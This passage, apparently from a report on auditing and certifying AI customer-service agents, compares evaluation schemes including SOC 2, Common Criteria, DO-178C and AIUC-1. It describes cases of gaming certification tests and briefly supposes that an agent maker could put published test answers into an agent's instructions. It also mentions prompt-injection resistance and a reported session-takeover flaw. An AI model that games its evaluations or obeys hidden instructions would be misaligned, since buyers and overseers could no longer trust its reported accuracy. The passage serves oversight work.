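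The best evidence on payment comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, with about half randomly selected for new rules. Under these rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the factories choose them. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

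Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of that cut came from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives, rather than the choice of firm, improved the reporting.

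The result for false reports probably applies fairly well to AI agents, since their sellers have the same power over auditors that the factories had. AI auditors may care more about their public reputation, but a buyer can't count on that. The result for pollution is less likely to apply, because Gujarat's regulator could punish or close a factory, whereas a seller whose agent fails a voluntary audit might withhold the report.

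Repeating a measurement is also harder with an agent. A technician can go back to the same chimney, but the agent may have changed since the audit, so the second auditor needs the original transcripts. The repeat check can be small. If an auditor wrongly passed ten of 500 transcripts, a second auditor who regrades 100 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of those ten.

Random assignment requires enough competent auditors, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of experts as small. The Gujarat experiment also introduced a central fund and repeat checks, so it isn't clear how much random assignment would achieve without them. A trade association could copy the arrangement by having sellers pay into a fund and assigning each seller an auditor at random. A large buyer can choose and pay the auditor itself, and require the seller by contract to give the auditor access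 to its records. This would arguably earn the top grade for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

### Audits and official testing in 2026

Britain has treated AI auditing mainly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the wider market for checking AI systems. These companies added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, though independent third parties are a relatively small part of the market. The government that published the roadmap planned to make auditing more of a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. That government left office in 2026.

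A newer British toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector recommends tests by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the toolkit doesn't define how independent they must be. A department could follow this advice and still get a grade of 0 if its testers used the same model as the agent and relied on logs that the agent's operator can rewrite.

Governments also test models. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US centre had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

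Public funding avoids the payment problem, since these institutes don't need a developer's repeat business. But they have relied largely on developers' cooperation. They also concentrate on security and dangerous abilities, so they are unlikely to check how often a retailer's support agent misstates the returns policy.

In the United States, the main development of autumn 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

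- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for a first board review by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model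 safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. The December wording also makes the auditor's job unclear. An auditor who monitors safety is operating one of the controls, so someone else would have to check that work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would benefit if companies had to use accredited firms. This interest is a reason for caution about the proposed remedy, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the two-page accord.

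Anthropic has gone further than the accord's general wording. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and the team will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

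More than 100 researchers and others signed a stricter list of conditions, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings and no other significant business with the company. Accenture may not meet the last condition, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a large partnership to sell Claude-based services to businesses. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Anthropic still selects its evaluators and can presumably end their access.

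A buyer would not learn from any of these arrangements how accurate a particular agent is. An audit under the accord could show that Anthropic's controls on Claude work, even though a support agent built on Claude gives customers the wrong delivery dates.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Sellers can object that audits cost too much. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost about $83 per customer for Fin, which has 12,000 customers, but $20,000 per customer for a startup with 50. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. However, the estimates from Brundage and colleagues are for examining a frontier developer, and checking one accuracy claim should cost far less. For example, regrading 500 conversations at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or sell related services, such as METR and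 UL Solutions. Their cost estimates may be well informed, but they have an interest in companies buying more audits.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a seller's logs contain trade secrets and personal data, and an auditor may also see details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under confidentiality agreements. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and publish a shortened report while the board receives the full one. An auditor checking a support agent could read transcripts in the seller's office and publish only the error count and the method.

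An auditor's independence matters more when more of the evidence is secret, because the public has to trust the auditor without seeing it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than the people affected. For example, a seller might advertise its agent as "independently audited" when the auditor looked only at data storage. A buyer should insist on seeing the audit's scope and exclusions, which a seller can disclose without revealing secrets.

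The hardest objection to answer is that audits lag behind the systems they assess. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes, with a yearly review of how the company makes decisions, an extra review after each major release, and automatic monitoring of the system's behaviour. An audit's conclusion would lapse once the conditions it depends on no longer held. Some schemes already repeat their tests on a schedule. Desai describes quarterly retests for AIUC-1, a certificate for agents.

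If a seller updates its agent every month and an audit takes three months, the audited accuracy figure will describe a version that customers no longer use. But the seller's method for selecting and grading conversations may stay the same for a year or more. The auditor can examine that method in depth once, let the seller apply it to each new version, and regrade a random sample of the results before the seller publishes each new figure.

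## Certification in other software markets

Audit reports are long and often confidential, so many buyers see only a badge on the seller's website. Such badges come from certification, in which a body formally states that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Buyers of security software, medical records systems and aircraft have relied on certificates for decades, but some sellers in those markets obtained one without meeting the standard.

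Five points are useful for comparing certification schemes: whether the assessor measures how well the product performs or examines how its maker works, which version the certificate covers, who picks and pays the assessor, whether anyone makes unannounced checks, and what happens to a seller that cheats.

### SOC 2

SOC 2 is probably the badge that buyers of agents see most often. Intercom lists it among its certifications, and LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, announces a SOC 2 "recertification" in Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta*. Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is an opinion rather than a certification. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a vice president of the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, explains that a licensed accountant gives this opinion on a company's controls, which are safeguards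 and procedures such as cancelling a departing employee's passwords.

The opinion can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, so two companies with the same badge may have had very different examinations. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither type includes an error rate for the product. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is piloting a separate assurance offering for AI agents.

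The company being audited picks and pays the auditor, often with the help of a software vendor that collects the evidence. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of these vendors, some of which promise results within weeks or even hours. Many refer clients to a network of small accounting firms. An auditor in such a network has to please both the client and the vendor, and the vendor may matter more because it sends new clients.

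### The Delve affair

Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sold this kind of software. In December 2025 a spreadsheet that linked to its clients' draft audit reports became public, and an anonymous client analysed the drafts the following March. The resulting post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without doing the work. It also alleges that Delve supplied minutes for board meetings that never happened.

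The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about scanning devices. All 259 Type II reports had the same test results, including the same missing word. Each stated that the auditor couldn't test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. If the reports were correct, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer during the months examined.

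Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports. It says Delve provides a draft, then licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also says overlap is normal because most such vendors use a fixed set of controls based on published standards.

That is a good explanation for identical descriptions of controls, but not for identical findings. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers in the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be only about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be about one in 700 billion.

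The defence that these were only drafts is stronger, because an auditor could have replaced the findings after testing. DeepDelver compared drafts with several clients' published reports and found that the only change was an added digital signature. The auditors' working papers would show whether anyone tested anything between draft and publication, but they are not public.

Delve changed its position somewhat under pressure. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience, wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" and announced that it was removing some audit firms from its network. The founders still deny the allegations. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that on 3 April they called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign".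 By then, the startup accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms.

Corporate Compliance Insights describes the allegations as unproven. The AICPA says in an undated notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards and to refer unlicensed firms to state boards.

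Accountants check each other's work, but enrolled firms need a review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who opens a single SOC 2 file can't see that it matches the others. Under new guidance, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see signs of trouble should compare several files, often about five. If a firm copied half of its reports from one template, five random files would include at least two copies 81% of the time.

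A buyer can use the same method by asking for the full report and comparing it with another from the same auditor. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, advises companies to ask whether the auditor designed its own tests and whether the software vendor gave it any conclusions in advance. It also suggests picking five to ten controls at random and checking that each has current evidence.

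### Who buys a trust seal

A badge can mislead even if nobody fabricates a report, because the sellers who want it most may be the least trustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2006) examined this problem among websites that paid to display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. It compared these sites with hundreds of thousands of other popular ones, using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for harmful downloads and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

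Certified sites can be less trustworthy on average than other sites even if the seal doesn't make any site worse. Suppose 25 of 1,000 sites are untrustworthy. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, so perhaps 10% of the 975 honest sites buy one. A dubious site gains more, because wary visitors would otherwise leave, so perhaps 22% of the 25 buy one. If the issuer accepts everyone, 5.3% of the certified sites are untrustworthy, about twice the share among all 1,000. Certified sites are safer than average only if the issuer rejects more than about 55% of the untrustworthy applicants.

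The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. He made this comparison because certified sites might also look worse if they do more business online and so have more ways to annoy people. Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

TRUSTe was supposed to review its clients every year. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

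A new certificate for AI agents could attract the wrong vendors in the same way, since an established vendor with good references needs it less than an unknown startup does. This effect fades once every large customer demands the certificate, as many do with SOC 2, because nearly every vendor then applies. But if nearly every vendor also passes, the certificate gives a buyer almost no information. Buyers can check for this by asking the certifier how many applicants it has turned down.

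### Software built to pass the test

Testing the product directly avoids some of these problems, but it gives the seller a different way to cheat. After 2009 the US government paid doctors to adopt certified electronic health records. Makers chose and paid an approved body to test their software using published procedures. One test checked whether the software could handle a standard set of drug codes.

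In May 2017 the Justice Department announced that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest makers of electronic health records software, would pay $155 million to settle allegations that it had cheated on its certification test. According to the department, the company had typed the 16 drug codes the test required directly into its software, instead of letting the software look up any code in the complete database. The department also alleged that the product didn't always record orders for diagnostic imaging reliably or check for dangerous drug interactions. The settlement did not include a finding of liability.

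This trick would rarely have worked if the tester had drawn 16 codes at random from the full list. Even software that held 80% of the codes would have passed only 3% of the time. An agent's maker could cheat in a similar way by putting the answers to a published set of support questions into the agent's instructions, but the agent would still fail on the customer's own questions.

A technician who had worked with eClinicalWorks's software for New York City uncovered the problem, not the certifier. The technician received about $30 million as a whistleblower. In 2019 another maker, Greenway Health, paid $57.25 million to settle allegations that it had modified the software it used in its certification test. The government had required certifiers to check a random 2% of certificates in real clinics, but it stopped enforcing that rule in September 2017, four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement.

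Antivirus laboratories have caught cheating themselves. In April 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly withdrew that year's certifications from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. It had submitted a version in which a detection engine licensed from Bitdefender was on by default. In the version most of its customers used, the engine was off by default, and few people change a default setting. Days later the laboratories also withdrew certifications from Tencent, whose product contained optimisations that helped in tests but gave ordinary users little benefit.

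The laboratories could prove this because anyone could download the public version and compare it with the one submitted. A tester can make a similar comparison for an agent by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and running the test there. The comparison should include the effort setting. This is harder when the seller configures the agent separately for each client, because there may be no ordinary version to compare.

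### Common Criteria and the fixed configuration

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, deals with the version problem by requiring the maker to specify exactly what is being evaluated. The maker writes a document called a security target, which lists the product's exact version and settings, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. A licensed laboratory, which the maker picks and pays, checks the product against that document. A national body, usually part of the government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

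Evaluations traditionally have a level from EAL1 to EAL7. The level indicates how deeply the laboratory examined the product, though people often read it as a grade of security. At EAL1, the laboratory tests the product against its documentation. At EAL4, it also studies the detailed design and source code, and at EAL7 it expects a mathematical proof that the design meets the security requirements. A product with modest security claims can have a higher level than one that resists far more attacks, if the second product's maker paid for a shallower evaluation.

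Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, with an addition for its process for fixing flaws. The certificate covered the operating system with one specific service pack and one patch. The requirements Microsoft chose assumed that users were a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and that every other computer on the network was under the same management. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and related versions of Windows. The worm didn't contradict the certificate, because attacks from strangers' computers were outside its assumptions. An agent's maker could similarly get an accurate certificate for an agent that behaves well as long as no customer tries to trick it.

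Customers also had to choose between keeping the certified configuration and installing the patch that Microsoft had released for the flaw in July. Installing the patch was the sensible choice. The scheme lets makers extend a certificate to a changed product, with a light review for minor changes and a new evaluation for major ones, but a customer under attack can't wait for either.

The participating governments have since acted to stop makers from choosing easy promises. Under rules agreed in 2014, countries generally recognise each other's certificates above EAL2 only if the product meets a shared set of requirements for its type, such as those for firewalls. The American scheme has replaced the levels with such requirements in its own evaluations. Shared requirements for refund agents would likewise stop a seller from defining errors in a way that excludes its agent's worst ones.

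### TPC and audited results

In the 1980s, database companies advertised speed records from tests that each company had adapted to suit itself. Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council, or TPC, in 1988 to agree on common tests. In its best-known benchmark, TPC-C, simulated clerks enter orders and payments for a wholesale supplier. The score is the number of new orders per minute, but it counts only if at least 90% of them finish within five seconds. The system must also pass separate tests showing that it doesn't lose data when something breaks.

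The maker runs the test itself, hires a TPC-certified auditor, and then publishes a full disclosure report. The report lists the hardware, software, settings and prices in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Rivals can challenge the result within 60 days. They are good reviewers because they understand the technology and want to find mistakes.

Disclosure also shows customers the price of a record-setting system. In December 2010 Oracle reported 30.2 million new orders per minute on a system priced at about $30 million. Few customers would buy such a system, but they could see exactly what had produced the figure. A vendor that reports an agent's accuracy at maximum effort could similarly disclose the cost per conversation.

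Published rules still leave loopholes. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database purely to inflate its results on an earlier TPC benchmark. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, which didn't prohibit such options. The TPC then banned "benchmark specials", features that exist mainly to improve a score. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising a comparison with IBM before submitting the supporting result. A fine that small can't have deterred Oracle much, but rivals and journalists publicized it to customers.

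### DO-178C and the severity of failure

Some important failure rates are too low to measure by testing. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of that rate through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993.

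The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires evidence of how the maker wrote and tested the software. It requires more evidence when a failure could cause more harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
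| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An independent check means that someone other than the person who did the work verifies it. That person can work for the same company.

The standard also sets how thoroughly the code must be tested at each level. Suppose a program pays an invoice if the account is on an approved list and either the amount is under $500 or a manager has approved it. Level C requires tests that run every instruction, so one test that makes a payment could be enough. Level B requires tests that produce both outcomes, paying and not paying. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests.

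All of this depends on rating the severity correctly. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS worked as specified. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

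It still makes sense to require more evidence for agents that could do more harm. The wholesaler from the pilot needs far less evidence for an agent that drafts entries than for one that pays suppliers overnight, even if both run on the same model. Like a reliability claim, the rating applies to the deployment, not the model. The assumption that a clerk will notice mistakes is the same kind Boeing made about pilots, so the wholesaler should test it before using it to lower a rating.

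### Features that went with honest results

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Version covered | Who picks and pays | Checks beyond the scheduled assessment | Consequences of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls | The maker's systems over a past period | The maker | None on the maker; peer review of auditors every three years | Discipline for the auditor |
| TRUSTe seal | Privacy policy and practices | The site at its last review | The site | Few | TRUSTe rarely withdrew a seal |
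| US health records | Performance on set tests | A listed version | The maker | Random checks in clinics, optional in practice since 2017 | Large settlements after whistleblowers came forward |
| Antivirus tests | Measured detection | The version tested | Laboratories choose the tests, makers often pay | Comparison with the public version | Public loss of certificates |
| Common Criteria | Security functions and design | One exact configuration | The maker | None routinely | Certificate can be withdrawn |
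| TPC | Measured speed and price | One exact configuration | The maker | Challenges from rivals | Withdrawn results, small fines |
| DO-178C | Development and test records | One software version in one aircraft design | The maker, under a regulator | Regulator can inspect | Regulator can refuse approval or ground the aircraft |

Makers pay for certification in nearly all of these schemes, including the TPC's, so payment by the seller doesn't by itself make results false. Such payment matters more when nobody else can see the evidence. A TPC auditor who approved a bad result would expect a competitor to read the full report within weeks, but an auditor who signed a SOC 2 report without doing the tests could expect hardly anyone to compare it with another client's. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors also supports independent rechecking, though it changed the auditors' pay at the same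 time.

Only the antivirus laboratories caught cheating through their own checks, by comparing the submitted product with the one on sale. A technician exposed eClinicalWorks, a leak and a suspicious client led to the accusations against Delve, and an academic using someone else's data found the pattern in TRUSTe's seals. The antivirus scheme may therefore appear to have more cheating than some others simply because the laboratories checked for it. Similarly, a certifier of agents may never have withdrawn a certificate because its clients are honest or because it doesn't check them.

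These seven cases come from markets that differ in many ways besides their rules, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Still, three practices seem cheap and plausible for agents: drawing the test questions after the seller has submitted its product, testing through an ordinary customer account, and publishing enough for a rival to dispute the result. Each makes a specific, documented kind of cheating harder without depending on an unusually honest assessor.

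### Where agents break the old assumptions

Common Criteria, the TPC and DO-178C all assume that the product stays the same until its maker deliberately releases a new version. Agents change more often and less visibly, so a certificate for an exact configuration might be accurate for only a few weeks. A certificate without a version would last longer, but nobody could tell which version of the agent it described. One workable compromise is to certify a single version and have the certificate lapse unless the agent passes a private retest after every change.

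Conventional certification also relies on repeatable behaviour. If a payment program rejects an unapproved account in a test, it will normally do so again under the same conditions, so one test per rule is often enough. But an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs will pass a single test of that rule 95% of the time. If it breaks each of ten rules at that rate, and the failures are independent, it will pass all ten tests about 60% of the time. The certifier therefore has to repeat each test many times.

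The hardest assumption to replace is that the specification is complete. Under DO-178C, the maker must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and must be able to justify every piece of code by a requirement. Nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside a language model. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either, because a single prompt runs most of the program that operates the model, whatever the answer is. A retailer also can't list every request that customers might make, the way a government can list drug codes.

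A retailer can specify completely what the agent must never be able to do. For example, ordinary software between the agent and the payment system can block every refund above $50. That software has fixed versions, repeatable behaviour and a one-line requirement, so an assessor can test it with the methods already used to certify conventional software. The result will still hold after the seller replaces the model, provided that every refund has to pass through the blocking software. The agent's answers to customers don't pass through a comparable check, so evidence about their accuracy has to come from repeated sampling.

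## Certificates and insurance for AI agents

Since 2025, sellers of AI agents have been able to buy a certificate designed for their products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) issues it under a standard called AIUC-1, which combines an audit of the seller's safeguards with tests of the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification together. Intercom displays the AIUC-1 badge. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BlackLine, which sells accounting software, called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate.

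### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reprints the standard as it stood on 15 July 2026. That version has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Resist hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads |
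| Safety | 12 | Block harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations and unsafe tool calls, and test for both |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs, and name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement lists core controls and usually some optional ones. A few requirements are entirely optional, including the one for flagging high-risk outputs for human review. The core controls on tool use include caps on the transactions an agent makes on its own, but human approval of sensitive actions is optional. Tamper-evident logs, which would reveal missing entries, are also optional. A certified agent may therefore lack a record that could support a claim about everything it did.

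Two of the four reliability requirements are for safeguards, and the other two are for tests by outside experts at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists the hallucination tests as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech, and its *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists the tool-call tests as mandatory for agents that automate work.

The tool-call test checks for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope. It should catch a $400 refund by an agent with a $50 limit. But a $40 refund on the wrong order is within the agent's authority, and none of the four requirements clearly covers it. The requirements also don't measure how often the agent completes its task or whether it gives the same answer twice.

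### No pass mark and no repeated runs

The published standard calls for a defined scope and method, a report of the results and a record of what the company fixed. It doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate or a minimum number of test cases, and it doesn't require testers to run any case more than once. AIUC may apply its own threshold when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but as far as a buyer can tell from the standard, one certified agent could hallucinate in 0.5% of answers and another in 5%.

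The closest thing to a performance threshold is in the accountability domain, where a named person must approve significant changes, such as a 10% shift in test performance. An agent could drop from 99% to 90% accuracy, making ten times as many errors, without reaching that threshold. In the same filing, AIUC gives banks stricter advice, suggesting that they record the acceptance criteria for each test alongside the results.

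A certificate lasts 12 months if the agent is tested every quarter. If the seller switches to a new model between those tests, the standard requires internal testing and approval but no immediate outside retest. It's unclear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) found no published procedure or grace period. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it benefits if companies worry about failing.

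The test results go to the certified company, so buyers have to ask for them. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, an explainer from Intercom, advises buyers to request the full report, which should give the product's scope, the version of the standard and the evaluation results. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results and the number of failures before any fixes, since a repaired agent may still fail on new cases.

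### What ElevenLabs's certificate covers

ElevenLabs sells a platform that businesses use to build voice agents. In early 2026 it announced an AIUC-1 certificate and the first insurance policy based on one. ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". The announcement omits the number of failures and the model versions, languages and tools tested.

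Each category has about 417 tests on average. If the agent passed all 417 and the tests were independent, its failure rate on tests of that kind would probably be below 0.7%. But Mindgard points out that AIUC's scenarios include many variants of the same attack. If the 417 tests were variants of 40 attacks, a cautious buyer would count only 40 trials, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 7%. The tests simulate attacks and known kinds of failure, so neither figure estimates how often the agent misinforms an ordinary caller.

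ElevenLabs's certificate doesn't automatically cover the more than three million agents that run on its platform. A retailer that builds a returns agent there can't rely on the certificate for the parts it adds, such as its returns policy and its connection to the payment system. ElevenLabs says that customers' agents start "up to 75% of the way towards certification" and can earn their own certificates within weeks. One customer earned one in four weeks for an agent that answers property enquiries.

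### Who tests, certifies and sells

AIUC does most of the work behind the certificate.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Help the applicant fix gaps | AIUC |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Collect evidence and write the audit report | An accredited firm the applicant chooses, such as Schellman |
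| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange insurance | AIUC, with other insurers' capital |

The third and fourth tasks are an awkward combination because AIUC is partly testing its own advice. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how AIUC's team helps a company write missing policies and add safeguards, then tests the result. However, the outside auditors examine more than paperwork. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited firm, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs.

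The best-known criticism is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Zeltser. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools. The seller also picks the auditor, who will want repeat business. Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the agencies and ratings became inflated.

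AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. That argument is weaker if other insurers pay the claims, and TBPN Digest (2026) reports that AIUC relies on the balance sheets of existing insurers. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and earns commission on policies from partners such as Beazley, possibly with a bonus when claims are low.

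As an invented example, suppose AIUC earned 15% of a $100,000 premium plus a fifth of whatever the insurer had left after commission and claims. A $1 million claim would cost AIUC its $17,000 bonus, while the insurer would lose about $915,000. The insurer could also end the partnership, which would probably hurt AIUC more than losing the bonus. The founders' argument is therefore partly right, but it depends on the insurer checking AIUC's work. It is also weaker for companies that buy a certificate without insurance, since their failures produce no claims.

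One advantage of AIUC's central role is that a seller can't shop around for a lenient tester, as it can with SOC 2. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest. Its filing warns banks that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use of AI is properly configured and controlled, and the warning is worth taking seriously because AIUC sells certificates.

### The AICPA and the Cloud Security Alliance

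*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' body, partnered on 19 October 2026 to offer a joint certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA has professional standards and a disciplinary process, so its involvement could answer part of Zeltser's criticism about who oversees the auditors. But the main conflict of interest would remain if AIUC still ran the tests and sold the insurance. The AICPA's members also stand to gain a new line of work.

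Buyers may also come across AIUC-1 in the STAR Registry, the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance's public list of cloud and AI providers. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that certified companies could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, lists the alliance among the standard's technical contributors. According to the alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, each outside certification's own governing body issues and maintains it, so the listing isn't a second check of the agent.

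Registry entries can be very brief. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for a company that sells AI sales coaching, gives "AIUC-1 v1.0" and the date 21 July 2025, but no test results, model version or list of tools. If the certificate dates from that day, it expired in July 2026 unless Alpharun renewed it. Version 1.0 predates a January 2026 revision that, according to Mindgard, changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents.

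### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies management

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to run its AI work. A company could have all of these and still sell an agent that gets one answer in ten wrong.

A certificate's wording can obscure what was certified. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample scope statement for an invented company that sells the "Debra AI Agent". The statement names the agent, but the certificate covers the management system governing the company's role as a provider, so a salesperson could easily but wrongly describe Debra as "ISO 42001 certified".

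Certifiers are more closely supervised for ISO/IEC 42001 than for AIUC-1. Accredited bodies issue the ISO certificates under rules set by a companion standard. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists its requirements on impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' technical competence. The ISO certificate gives buyers a better-supervised assessment of the company, while AIUC-1's assessment is less independent but includes tests of the agent. Zeltser advises checking for both, but even together they don't provide an error rate.

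### The Agent Reliability Profile

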